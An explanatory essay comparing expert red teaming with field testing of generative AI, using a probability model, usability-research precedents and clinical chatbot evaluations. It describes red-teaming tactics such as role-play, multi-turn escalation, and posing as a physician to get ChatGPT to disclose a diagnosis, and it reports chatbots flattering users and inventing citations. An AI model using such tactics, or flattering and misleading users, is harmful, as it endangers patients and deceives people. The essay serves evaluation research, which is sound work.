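# Expert red teaming and field testing with diverse users: who finds which harms in generative AI

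## Two ways of testing: expert red teaming and field testing

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to requests in plain language. People can ask for almost anything, so no developer can check every answer in advance. Much testing is done by automatic benchmarking, in which a program gives the system a fixed set of questions and scores the replies. Two other methods use human testers. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system produce harmful or forbidden output. In field testing, people use the system for ordinary purposes in realistic conditions while evaluators observe.

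Evaluators use both methods to look for social harm, meaning harm to people or groups through a system's content or use. One such harm is stereotyping, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) counts image generators that reproduced harmful stereotypes among the technology's early public failures. Another is bad advice. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false claim by its customer-service chatbot, a case that *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) cites when explaining why businesses want chatbots that do not invent facts. A system can also exclude people, and *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) gives the example of a public-service chatbot whose information is accurate but comes in a format that people with disabilities cannot use. Over-reliance, where people hand over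 judgements they ought to make themselves, builds up slowly, and *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) traces its psychological effects to a long run of exchanges rather than to any one output.

Someone who reads transcripts can spot a slur or a false statement, but they could read everything the public-service chatbot wrote and find nothing wrong, because the harm falls on people who could not read it.

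### Who takes part and what they leave behind

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined both methods in its 2024 guidance on generative AI. It describes red teaming as a structured search for flaws in a system, such as inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs, often done in a controlled environment and together with the developers. It describes field testing as a way to learn how people use and make sense of AI-generated information, and what they then do with it.

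An expert red team is usually hand-picked. Some members know how to attack software, while others are domain experts, people with professional or academic knowledge of the field in which a harm arises, such as clinicians or lawyers. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it sought help from more than 50 experts. Gillespie and colleagues note that most of them came from cybersecurity or from "trust and safety", the work of policing content on online platforms. The organisers give a red team rules that define a bad outcome, and the team tries to bring one about, perhaps by role-play or by leading up to a forbidden request over many turns. This produces a collection of attacks and the model's replies. Evaluators often summarise it with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce an output they judge to break the rules.

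Field testing needs far more people than expert red teaming, but they need less skill. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) envision hundreds or even thousands of participants who return over days or weeks, so that evaluators can see how people adapt to the system. Participants receive a task but are not told to try to make the system fail. Evaluators collect transcripts, usage logs and questionnaire answers. In a pilot by NIST (2025), red teamers reported how many of their attacks had worked, while field testers said how likely they were to cook the meal a chatbot had planned for them.

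Developers can use either method before or after release. Before release, a field test has to imitate the conditions in which people will use the product. After release, an organisation can collect reports of harm from users, with their consent.

Failure rates from red teaming and field testing measure different things. If a red team succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, the 30% measures how often deliberate attempts to cause a failure succeed, not how often customers will encounter one. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), which outlines a testing programme, states that red teaming gives no direct insight into whether a failure occurs in regular use. A large field test can estimate how often failures occur in regular use, at least for harms common enough to appear in the sample.

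### From war games to chatbots

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. American planners used the same colours in the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing, using red teams to simulate attacks on classified systems and report the weak points. Organisations outside government later hired "tiger teams" for similar work.

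After the attacks of September 2001, the US military broadened the meaning of "red teaming". Its new courses taught officers to counter groupthink by questioning the assumptions behind their own side's plans.

People working on generative AI use "red teaming" mainly in its older sense of attacking. In an early exercise, the AI company Anthropic told several hundred untrained crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to "make the AI behave badly". The practice spread quickly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The following summer, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked leading models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and in October 2023 a US executive order, since rescinded, made red teaming part of federal AI policy.

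Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed practitioners and attended three public events. They found that in most exercises, organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results. Participants nearly always draw out this behaviour by typing prompts into a system that is already built. Majumdar and colleagues think this seriously narrows red teaming. A red team in the military's later sense would have been involved from the start, asking whether the problem needed AI at all and whom the product might affect.

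Singh and colleagues observe that practitioners use the word "adversarial" inconsistently, sometimes for malicious behaviour and sometimes for any test under extreme or unexpected conditions. A computer-security team can assume there is an intruder, but with stereotyping or bad advice there may only be a person who asks an innocent question and gets a harmful answer. Some red teamers therefore pose as harmless users. Gillespie and colleagues give the example of someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. But a tester who plays this role has to know, or guess, what such a person would ask.

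### Knowledge, instruction and setting

Three things can vary separately between tests: what the tester knows, whether the organisers tell the tester to break the system or to use it, and whether the test takes place in a laboratory or in real use. The label "experts versus users" is convenient, but it combines all three.

| Activity | Tester's knowledge | Instruction | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
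| Expert red teaming | Professional, in attack methods or in a subject | Break it | Controlled |
| Public red teaming | Everyday, often with relevant lived experience | Break it | Controlled, often a timed event |
| Red teaming by crowdworkers | Everyday, usually without training | Break it | Paid online task |
| Field testing | Whatever the intended users know | Use it | Realistic, partly controlled |
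| Complaints about a released product | Whatever the actual users know | None | Real use |

Public red teaming is red teaming open to people with no security or AI background. Participants get the same instruction as expert red teamers, but they are the kind of people who take part in field testing. Schwartz and colleagues value it because members of the public may find uses that specialists would not consider, and failures across cultures or languages. Crowdworkers are similar to these volunteers, but they are paid and commonly work by the task or under a time limit.

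Lived experience is the knowledge that comes from belonging to a group or going through a situation. It doesn't determine how someone tests. A deaf person can red team a chatbot by attacking it or field test it by using it to book a train. A doctor who has been seriously ill has both professional knowledge and lived experience, so it would be a mistake to sort evaluators into one group with professional knowledge and another with lived experience.

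NIST's 2024 outline proposes that experts surface "narrow or targeted harms", while data from large numbers of ordinary people help to identify "systemic or diffuse" ones. This is plausible, but NIST treats it as a premise of the programme and gives no data for it. Showing that experts and crowds find different harms would also not be enough to show that expertise is the reason. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises from the first years of generative AI and found that crowds worked under time limits, while subject experts had more open-ended assignments and sometimes got versions of the model without its safety measures. Crowds kept to areas where attacks succeeded easily, so more complex risks could go untested. Differences in knowledge may partly explain this, but so may the time limits, and a comparison in which both vary cannot separate their effects.

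Test settings also vary in how closely they resemble ordinary use. Schwartz and colleagues place their field testers in a "simulated sandbox", a protected copy of the conditions of use. This is more natural than telling testers to attack the system, but less natural than someone using it alone on their phone late at night.

### One classroom, tested both ways

In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas work through an invented case in which a high school has a quiz generator and study aid for English pupils aged 14 to 16, and another tool that helps science teachers prepare and mark work. When evaluators consult the school and its community, the main worry is over-reliance, which the authors define as "offloading cognitive agency to the AI chatbot". They treat it as a spectrum, with reasonable reliance at one end.

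In the field test, a pupil spends 10 to 15 minutes taking a grammar and vocabulary quiz through the tool, which also gives feedback on the answers. The evaluators do not help. They keep the pupil's answers, the tool's feedback and every message between the two. Then they check whether the tool's "correct" answers agree with the teacher's materials, and whether the pupil asked for confirmation or challenged a mark. The most informative cases are those where the tool marks a right answer wrong. A pupil who objects is relying on the tool reasonably, while one who repeatedly gives way has moved towards over-reliance. The evaluators turn each question into a yes-or-no criterion so they can add up results from many classrooms.

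That coding will often be ambiguous if it relies on the message log alone, because a pupil who never questions a mark may be deferring to the machine or may have seen that the mark was right. The evaluators can settle some of these cases by checking the answers, and a questionnaire afterwards would help with others.

The red team, made up of teachers, pupils, administrators and IT staff, meets for a one-day workshop. Its members try to make the tool do the work for them. One might type "Just write the final essay answer for me", and another might claim to be a teacher in a hurry, to find out whether the tool treats teachers and pupils differently. They record each prompt and reply, and whether the tool complied at once or required an outline first. They also note when a guardrail (a rule about what an application may and may not tell a user) took effect, and which wording got round it. Briggs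 and colleagues sensibly add that the team should ask whether a typical pupil or teacher could plausibly reproduce the prompts that worked.

If the workshop shows that the tool will write whole essays on request, the school learns that this shortcut exists but not how many pupils take it. The field test might reveal that some pupils accept wrong marks without question, even if nobody at the workshop thought of that problem. But it could miss the essay shortcut, since few teenagers will ask the tool to do their homework during an observed quiz.

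The case also shows that "experts versus users" describes the two methods poorly. The red team includes pupils with no special expertise, and the field testers of the science tool are science teachers, who are domain experts doing their ordinary work. Briggs and colleagues describe a design and report no results from a real school.

### The case for using the methods together

Schwartz and colleagues distinguish between first-order effects, which are a system's immediate outputs and may be inaccurate, toxic or biased, and second-order effects, which are the longer-term consequences of use, such as changes in how people behave or work. They argue that benchmarks can measure only first-order effects, because benchmarks leave out what people do with an answer.

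Their remedy starts by asking the people a system will affect what matters in their own setting. Red teaming then identifies failures, and field testing determines to what extent those failures occur in regular use. Field testing can also inform red teaming, since repeated ordinary queries may expose weaknesses that no attacker had tried. At the invented school, evaluators could search the field transcripts for any pupil who typed something like the red team's successful essay prompt. If the field test showed pupils accepting wrong marks, a red team could then test how easily the tool can be led to mark wrongly.

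Schwartz and Waters support the same programme with a comparison from medicine. They think most AI evaluation resembles a clinical trial, which tests a compound under tight control, and that the field lacks something like epidemiology, which follows what happens across a population. They use Waters's term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret replies and adapt a tool to their own ends. They want evaluators to measure this variety, which benchmarks filter out, and propose a testing sandbox with large remote panels. Because evaluators cannot ethically expose participants to high-stakes harms, the panels would test for those risks with proxy tasks, which are safer stand-ins for the real situation, and this makes the method least realistic for the gravest harms.

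An obvious objection to both methods is that they take more time and resources than an automated benchmark. Field tests require repeated sessions and the safeguards of research on human subjects, and red teamers need protection from the distressing material they provoke. Schwartz and colleagues accept this, and also concede that feedback from thousands of people does not automatically yield conclusions about society at large.

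A less obvious weakness is that *Reality Check*, a position paper, gives reasons to expect the two methods to complement each other but reports no trial in which they did. The documents that share its view are not independent of it, so their agreement about what each method finds should count as roughly one opinion. Reva Schwartz, its first author, helped lead the work on NIST's 2024 guidance and is also first author of *CIRCLE* and of the sandbox proposal. Briggs, Westling and Skeadas co-wrote *CIRCLE*.

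## Why different testers find different harms: a simple model

Elementary probability shows when experts and ordinary users should find different harms, and how much of the difference comes from the number of testers.

A tester finds a harm in three steps. The first is elicitation, which means getting the system to produce the harmful behaviour. The second is recognition, or seeing that the behaviour is harmful once it has appeared. The tester then has to report it, since a developer learns nothing from a harm that someone noticed and kept quiet about. Each step has a probability, given that the step before it succeeded, and the tester's chance of finding the harm, p, is the product of the three:

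p = P(elicit) × P(recognise) × P(report)

A low value for any one term lowers p. A dietitian would spot dangerous advice at once but may never type the question that prompts it, while a teenager may type that question and believe the answer.

Suppose that n testers work independently, so that one person's success or failure has no bearing on another's. If they all have the same p, each misses the harm with probability 1 − p, and all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

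1 − (1 − p)^n

### Three invented harms

In this model, a company asks 20 experts to red team a chatbot and 1,000 ordinary users to field test it. The chatbot can cause three harms. Harm A is dangerous dieting advice, which it gives only after a long and skilful role-play. Harm B is wrong information about benefits, which it gives to people who ask in a regional dialect because it misreads their questions. Harm C is flattery. The chatbot tells people that their bad plans are excellent, and they enjoy hearing it. Every figure in the table is invented.

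| Harm | Testers | Elicit | Recognise | Report | p | Chance that the group finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: needs skilled probing | 20 experts | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| A: needs skilled probing | 1,000 users | 0.008 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.86 |
| B: appears only in a dialect | 20 experts | 0.002 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| B: appears only in a dialect | 1,000 users | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.998 |
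| C: pleases the user | 20 experts | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| C: pleases the user | 1,000 users | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.00025 | 0.22 |

The experts are almost certain to find harm A. The users also do surprisingly well, because although each is a hundred times less likely than an expert to find it, there are fifty times as many of them. The experts nearly always miss harm B, because hardly any of them would think to write in the dialect, whereas 2% of the users speak it. Both groups encounter harm C equally often and differ only in how often they recognize the flattery. Half of the experts do, compared with one user in 200.

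If the company doubled its red team to 40, its chance of finding harm B would rise from 2% to 4%. Assuming the three discoveries are independent, the experts alone would find all three harms about 1% of the time, the users alone 19%, and the two groups together 72%.

### Testers who miss the same things

When every tester has p = 0, the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0)^n, which is zero for any n. In this model, that is the main problem with a homogeneous evaluator pool, meaning everyone who probes a system or judges its outputs. A thousand testers who cannot write the dialect are no more likely to find harm B than one such tester. A zero probability of recognizing the harm has the same effect, but it is harder to notice because the transcripts may already contain the harmful output.

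In the example, a user who speaks the dialect elicits harm B every time and has a p of 0.3, so one such user is worth about 60 users drawn at random.

The chance of discovery also depends heavily on whether users are recruited independently. Suppose that the dialect's speakers all live in one town out of ten, where they make up a fifth of the residents, and that the company recruits all 1,000 users from a single town chosen at random. The average user still has a p of 0.006, but the company will find harm B only if it picks that town. The chance of discovery therefore falls from 0.998 to about 0.1, and recruiting more users from the same town would not raise it.

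### What a clean result can rule out

A red team can show that a failure is possible, but estimating its rate requires a field test whose participants resemble the real users. If 12 of 1,000 field-test sessions contain wrong information about benefits, the estimated failure rate is 1.2%.

Often, though, the count is zero. Medical researchers have long faced this problem, since a small trial of a new treatment may produce no serious complications. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains how to put an upper limit on the true rate in such cases. If the true rate of an event is π, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − π)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for π gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any rate above this limit, the chance of seeing no events is below 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for all but small samples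 the limit is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this shortcut to surgeons for samples above 30 and credit it to Hanley.

A thousand sessions without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For a product that handles five million conversations a day, that still allows up to 15,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to ten a day, the company would need 1.5 million sessions without a failure, far more than a field test with a few thousand participants would produce.

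The limit is much higher for small groups of users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. Of the 1,000 users in the example, about 20 speak the dialect. If all 20 had trouble-free sessions, the exact formula would still allow a failure rate of up to 14% for people like them.

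The meaning of a zero count also depends on who was counting. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before they accept that it found none. For example, a user who receives the flattery in harm C recognises and reports it only one time in 400. Even if it occurred in every one of the 1,000 sessions, there would be an 8% chance that nobody complained. This is above the 5% threshold, so a lack of complaints could not rule out any rate of flattery. Evaluators who read the transcripts could detect it far more reliably, provided they can recognise it.

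The 3/n rule uses only the number of clean cases. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should combine this number with whatever else they know, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative," because a deliberately cautious upper limit can mislead them in later decisions. For AI testing, this is a good argument for running both red teams and field tests. If a red team has already found a failure with a prompt that ordinary people might type, a clean field test should not persuade anyone that the true rate is close to zero.

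### The precedent of software usability

The model's figures are made up, but researchers have compared experts with ordinary users before. From about 1990, software usability specialists argued over two ways of finding faults in an interface. In a user test, ordinary people carry out tasks while an observer notes where they have trouble. In an expert inspection, called heuristic evaluation, specialists judge the screens against established design principles.

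Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted the discovery formula to five user tests and six inspections. They multiplied it by the total number of problems in the interface, which they also had to estimate. The curve followed the data closely for up to 15 testers. One tester had a 0.31 probability of finding an average problem, and at that rate five testers would find 84% of the problems. But the probability varied widely. For a large office suite it was only 0.12, so five users would find less than half of the problems. Fifteen users found 145 problems in that suite, and 76 of these troubled only one user each, which suggests that many more remained.

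Nielsen and Landauer also separated two of the steps in the model above. In a user test, the participant has to run into the problem and the observer has to notice.

Their single average probability overestimates how many harms testers will find when some are much harder to find than others. The invented experts have an average p of 0.084 across the three harms, so the formula predicts that 20 of them will find 83% of the harms. Calculating each harm separately gives 55%, because the experts keep finding the easy one while the dialect problem stays hidden. A flat discovery curve may only mean that the testers have found all the problems that people like them can find.

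Early comparisons of methods seemed to favour the experts. In *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World*, Jeffries, Miller and colleagues (1991) had several groups evaluate a Hewlett-Packard graphical interface before its release. Four specialists who inspected it found 105 of the 206 problems on the combined list, and a test with six users found 31. The specialists' lead was smaller among the third of problems that raters judged most severe (28 against 18) than among the least severe third (52 against 2). No single specialist found more than 42 problems, so the specialists' total depended on having several of them.

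Maguire and Isherwood (2019), in *A Comparison of User Testing and Heuristic Evaluation Methods*, found an even more lopsided result with 16 people in each group and two commercial websites. The experts alone found 81% of the problems, the users alone found 10%, and both groups found the remaining 9%. But the users were given tasks to complete, while the experts could explore freely. The users made 227 reports of 36 different problems, and the experts made 298 reports of 166. That is what one would expect if the tasks kept sending the users to the same few pages, since p is zero for a problem on a page that nobody opens. As with the crowds and experts in early red-teaming exercises, the comparison cannot separate the effect of what the testers knew from the effect of what the organisers asked them to do.

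Two equally good methods can also produce different lists of problems. Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, showed this with 17 leading professional teams' evaluations of the same hotel-booking website. Eight teams used expert inspection and nine used user tests. Musgrove reduced about 600 reports to 145 distinct problems. Of these, 34 were reported only by inspection teams, 39 only by user-test teams, and 72 by teams of both kinds.

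Most of the apparent specialisation of inspection and user testing was luck. Lauesen and Musgrove calculated what would happen if both kinds of team were equally likely to spot any given problem. For each problem, they treated every report as a ball dropped at random into one of 17 bowls, one for each team, with no more than one ball per bowl. Only one team reported each of 54 problems, so those were bound to be exclusive to one method. Adding up the expected values across all problems gives about 31 exclusive to the inspection teams and 37 exclusive to the user-test teams, very close to the real counts.

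They limit this conclusion to conditions like those of the exercise, where the website was finished, its most obvious faults had already been fixed, and top-level experts could test it as customers would. An expert can fairly easily play someone booking a hotel room, but would find it much harder to play a native speaker of a dialect they don't know, so the result does not show that experts could replace users in finding harm B. It does mean that anyone comparing a red team's findings with those of field testers should first work out how much the two lists would differ by chance.

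Experts also differ in how many problems they find. Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, found that usability specialists did better at inspection than non-specialists, and that "double experts", who also knew the kind of interface being tested, did better still. According to Nielsen and Landauer's paper, an average non-specialist found 22% of the problems in a telephone banking system, a usability specialist 41% and a double expert 60%. This fits the idea that a domain expert has a higher p than a general-purpose tester, at least for problems in that domain.

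### When evaluators see different problems in the same session

Jacobsen, Hertzum and John isolated the recognition step in *The evaluator effect in usability studies* by giving four evaluators the same videotapes of four user-test sessions. Because everyone watched the same events, their lists could differ only in what each evaluator noticed and counted as a problem. Together they listed 93 problems. Only 20% of these appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one.

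Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, repeated this with 19 experienced professionals. Nine of them watched recordings of users guided by a moderator, and each reported, on average, a third of the problems the nine reported in total. In *The evaluator effect* (2003), a review of 11 studies, agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%, and the disagreement extended to severe problems and to experienced evaluators. The review's simplest remedy is to use more than one evaluator.

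A field test with 1,000 participants may therefore have an effective pool much smaller than 1,000. If two analysts read all the transcripts, a harm that neither recognises will go unrecorded unless a participant complains. A varied group of users elicits a wider range of harms, but this does little for recognition unless the people who read the results are varied too.

### Longer lists and false alarms

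The usability comparisons had a poor reputation by the end of the 1990s. In *Damaged Merchandise?*, Gray and Salzman (1998) examined five influential ones, including the study by Jeffries and colleagues, and concluded that each had problems establishing cause and effect or generalizing beyond its own conditions. Several used very small groups, and with three or four people per method, one unusually sharp or careless evaluator (a "Wildcard", in their term) can produce the entire difference between methods. Others gave the groups different settings or different amounts of experience with the software. *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes*, a later paper, describes this line of research as having been in crisis for over a decade.

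Gray and Salzman's most important complaint is about counting problems. A list of problems that experts report mixes real ones with false alarms, and a longer list may just contain more false alarms. Gray and Salzman describe two experiments by R. W. Bailey and associates. In the first, experts had inspected an interface and identified 29 problems. The experimenters built one version that fixed all 29 and another that fixed only the first two problems to emerge from user tests. The version with two fixes improved on the original, and the version with 29 did no better than that. The second experiment, in which experts had identified 43 problems, had the same outcome. Gray and Salzman point out that the only measure was the total time users took, which could miss real faults, but they still suspect that inspection produces many more false alarms than hits.

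The discovery formula has no term for false alarms. It assumes a harm exists and models who will find it. In usability research, an experimenter can fix a supposed fault and see whether people work faster. No such test can quickly confirm a harm from stereotyping or flattery, and people who judge outputs often disagree about whether there is any harm. So a red team that reports 200 failures has not necessarily done better than a field test that reports 40.

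Elicitation is also less predictable with generative AI than it was in these studies. A badly placed button is there for every user, but a chatbot can answer the same question well one day and badly the next, so even a tester who knows what to type may need several attempts to elicit a harm.

### Does diversity beat ability?

People who argue for a varied group of testers often draw on a famous theorem from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The paper models each person as a procedure that searches for the best solution to a problem. Each procedure starts at some solution, moves to better ones by its own rules, and stops when those rules offer no further improvement. Group members work in relay, each starting where the last one got stuck, so the group stops only at a solution that none of them can improve.

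In Hong and Page's simulation, the possible solutions were 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each procedure tried three step lengths in turn, for instance 1, 4 and 11 places ahead. Hong and Page ranked all the procedures with steps of up to 20 places and compared the ten best with ten picked at random. Working as groups, the ten best reached an average value of 93.5 and the random ten 96.1, a result Hong and Page summed up as "diversity trumps ability". The best procedures tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in similar places.

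Hong and Page's theorem makes four main assumptions. No procedure ever makes a solution worse. None can find the best solution from every starting point. Wherever one procedure is stuck short of the best solution, some other procedure can improve on it. And one procedure is, on average, better than all the others. Suppose we draw a very large number, N, of procedures at random, with repeats allowed, and select the best N1 of them. Hong and Page proved that for some values of N and N1, the selected group will do worse than N1 procedures drawn at random.

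The mathematician Abigail Thompson thinks the theorem is close to empty. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), she explains that the proof works by filling the elite group with copies of a single procedure. If you draw 10,000 times from six different procedures, the best 50 draws will almost certainly all be copies of the top one. Together they achieve no more than one copy would, because each stops in the same place. Fifty random draws will very probably include all six procedures, which can always reach the best solution together by assumption, so the assumptions guarantee that the random group wins. Real job applicants do not come in thousands of identical copies, so the theorem offers no guidance on whom to hire. Thompson also found that the published statement needs an extra condition to be true.

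The simulation does not depend on copies, and Thompson reproduced it. But when Thompson assembled the most diverse groups possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random group. If diversity had caused the random groups' success, the most diverse groups should have done better. Thompson attributes that success to the well-known usefulness of randomness in computing. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated and analysed the models, is more moderate and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

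Even if the theorem were stronger, it would still concern differences in how people search for solutions. Hong and Page explicitly distinguish these from differences of race, gender or age, which may or may not accompany differences in method. A panel of testers who differ in race, gender and age could still all write the same sort of prompt.

The argument for varied testers does not depend on the theorem. Only one tester has to find a harm, so a group misses it only when all its testers fail together. If twenty experts each have a 5% chance of finding harm C, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 64%. If their training were so similar that they all succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 5%.

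But varied testers who replace skilled ones can miss harms that the skilled testers would find. Suppose the company could afford only 20 testers and picked them at random from its users. Their chance of finding harm B would be 11%, compared with 2% for the experts, but their chance of finding harm A would be only 4%, compared with 99% for the experts. They would almost never report harm C.

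## Exercise reports: what domain experts find

In usability research, specialists found more faults when they also knew the kind of product they were inspecting. There is no equally clean comparison for generative AI, but clinicians have published detailed accounts of testing chatbots on medical questions, including the answers they objected to and why.

### Three exercises in medicine

In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together clinicians, students and engineers, with at least one physician and one computer scientist at every table. The teams wrote difficult but realistic requests, like those a clinician might make when summarising a patient's notes or planning treatment. The organisers tested the resulting 376 prompts on three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023 and later on a fourth, GPT-4o. Two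 medical students judged each answer, and a third broke ties.

*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter workshop at a 2024 conference. Each group asked one of its clinicians to describe their normal work, tried parts of that work on any of four models, and reported answers that could harm a patient. Participants acted as well-meaning users, not attackers.

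For the third exercise, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) used 222 questions that people commonly type into search engines, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?", instead of looking for prompts themselves. They put the questions word for word to four public chatbots in late 2024. Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written which answer marked an answer as problematic if it was worse than what a board-certified colleague would write.

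| Exercise | Testers | Result | Commonest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 80 participants, then 6 medical students as reviewers | 303 of 1,504 answers inappropriate (20.1%), including 71 that could harm a patient (4.7%) | False or invented content (156 answers), bias (101) |
| Balazadeh and colleagues | 46 participants, 18 of them with a clinical background | 32 harmful prompts; no share, because groups recorded only failures | Invented content and misread images (6 each), wrong medical facts and fixation on a misleading detail (5 each) |
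| Draelos and colleagues | 15 physicians | 21.6% to 43.2% of answers problematic and 5.0% to 13.5% unsafe, depending on the chatbot | Failure to ask about the patient, missing information |

These percentages measure different things. Chang and colleagues' participants wrote their prompts to expose weaknesses, so the 20.1% is closer to an attack success rate than to a failure rate in ordinary use. Draelos and colleagues' figures are more worrying because they come from everyday questions.

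All of these models are now old, but newer ones have not reliably been safer. In Chang and colleagues' exercise, 81 of the 376 prompts got an acceptable answer from GPT-3.5 and an inappropriate one from at least one later version. More recent studies of narrower subjects also found unsafe advice. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, reviewers classed 28 of 300 answers about diabetic nerve pain as unsafe. In *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, reviewers classed 16 of 150 answers about mouth ulcers as potentially unsafe.

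### Why it took a clinician

The failures that Draelos and colleagues report took no skill to elicit, because they came from questions that worried parents and patients already ask, but they were hard to recognize. Asked about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested water or diluted fruit juice for "your baby". Babies under six months should not have water, which can fatally upset the balance of salts in their blood, and nothing in the answer's wording reveals the danger. Poor writing was the rarest fault in the study, so readers could not use clumsy prose as a warning sign.

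Omissions are harder to spot than errors because a reader can look up a doubtful claim but has to know the subject to notice that something is missing. One answer about a sudden change in bowel habits listed diet, stress, travel and infection, but left out cancer. Another explained how to tell whether a pain is heartburn and falsely reassured the reader that it was unlikely to come from the heart. The most common omission was a question that a doctor would have asked first. All four chatbots gave problematic answers about bleeding in pregnancy, where the likely causes depend on how far along the pregnancy is.

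Sometimes the user's question contained the mistake. A woman who asks how to treat "pregnancy sciatica" has diagnosed herself, and her back pain could be early labour. A parent who says a child has swallowed a penny may not have seen what the child swallowed, and a button battery is an emergency. The chatbots accepted both premises. *MedRedFlag* (2026), which compares models with clinicians on questions like these, reports that models often fail to redirect the user even when they detect the faulty premise. Users are badly placed to object because they believed the premise themselves. *But it sounded confident*, a study of lay users' medical decisions, starts from the related concern that people may act on overconfident advice without consulting a professional.

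Expertise also helped testers elicit failures. Chang and colleagues found that ChatGPT would say it was wrong to leave a patient's health information in a public place. But when a user who claimed to be a physician asked for a letter to leave in the lobby of the patient's office, it wrote one that included the diagnosis. A tester who asked only abstract questions about medical ethics would have missed this failure.

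The teams could detect some of the bias in that exercise only by comparing answers, which a patient who received a single plan could not have done. They submitted the same case several times and changed only the patient's race. In a case about a fall, the plan for a White patient included pain relief, but the plan for a Black patient did not.

Chang and colleagues describe the inappropriate answers as "subtle and time-consuming to verify", even for experts. Some citations had the right authors, title, journal and year, but the cited articles did not support the claims.

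Not every finding needed a doctor. In Balazadeh and colleagues' workshop, a participant uploaded the same X-ray twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o described how much straighter the spine had become. Anyone who looked at both pictures could have caught that. More importantly, none of the three exercises showed the same answers to laypeople, so the claim that laypeople would have missed the errors is an inference from the kind of errors they were. The inference is very strong for water and newborns, but weaker for an invented score or an identical X-ray.

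The same difficulty with omissions appears in current models. For *DistressBench*, a test from Scale AI (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the clinicians specified what a good reply to each should contain. Across 25 models, the median score was 71.4% of the weighted criteria and the best was 88.4%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that the clinicians wanted for directing the person to help. In most of those conversations, the model still offered some route to human help. A test that looked only for harmful statements or refusals would have passed nearly all of the conversations with these omissions.

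### How far experts agree

If recognising harms depends on expertise, it matters whether experts agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists trained together on the rating scales for 90 minutes, then each scored the replies alone, from 1 to 5 on eight qualities such as empathy and potential for harm.

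Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from the raters or error. A value below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor, and agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where a mistake would be most dangerous, and least about replies concerning attention-deficit disorder.

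The intraclass correlation also falls when the replies are all of similar quality, because there is little real difference to detect. The psychiatrists' scores typically deviated by only about half a point, which suggests less disagreement than the correlation of 0.087 does. But they disagreed widely on some questions. When rating how well the chatbot acknowledged its limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2.

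Interviews explained the gap in scores. The stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only when the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if it suggested professional help and did not pretend to offer therapy. The third cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and worried about answers "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". They disagreed about what a chatbot should do for a person in distress, not because anyone had misread a reply, so averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds.

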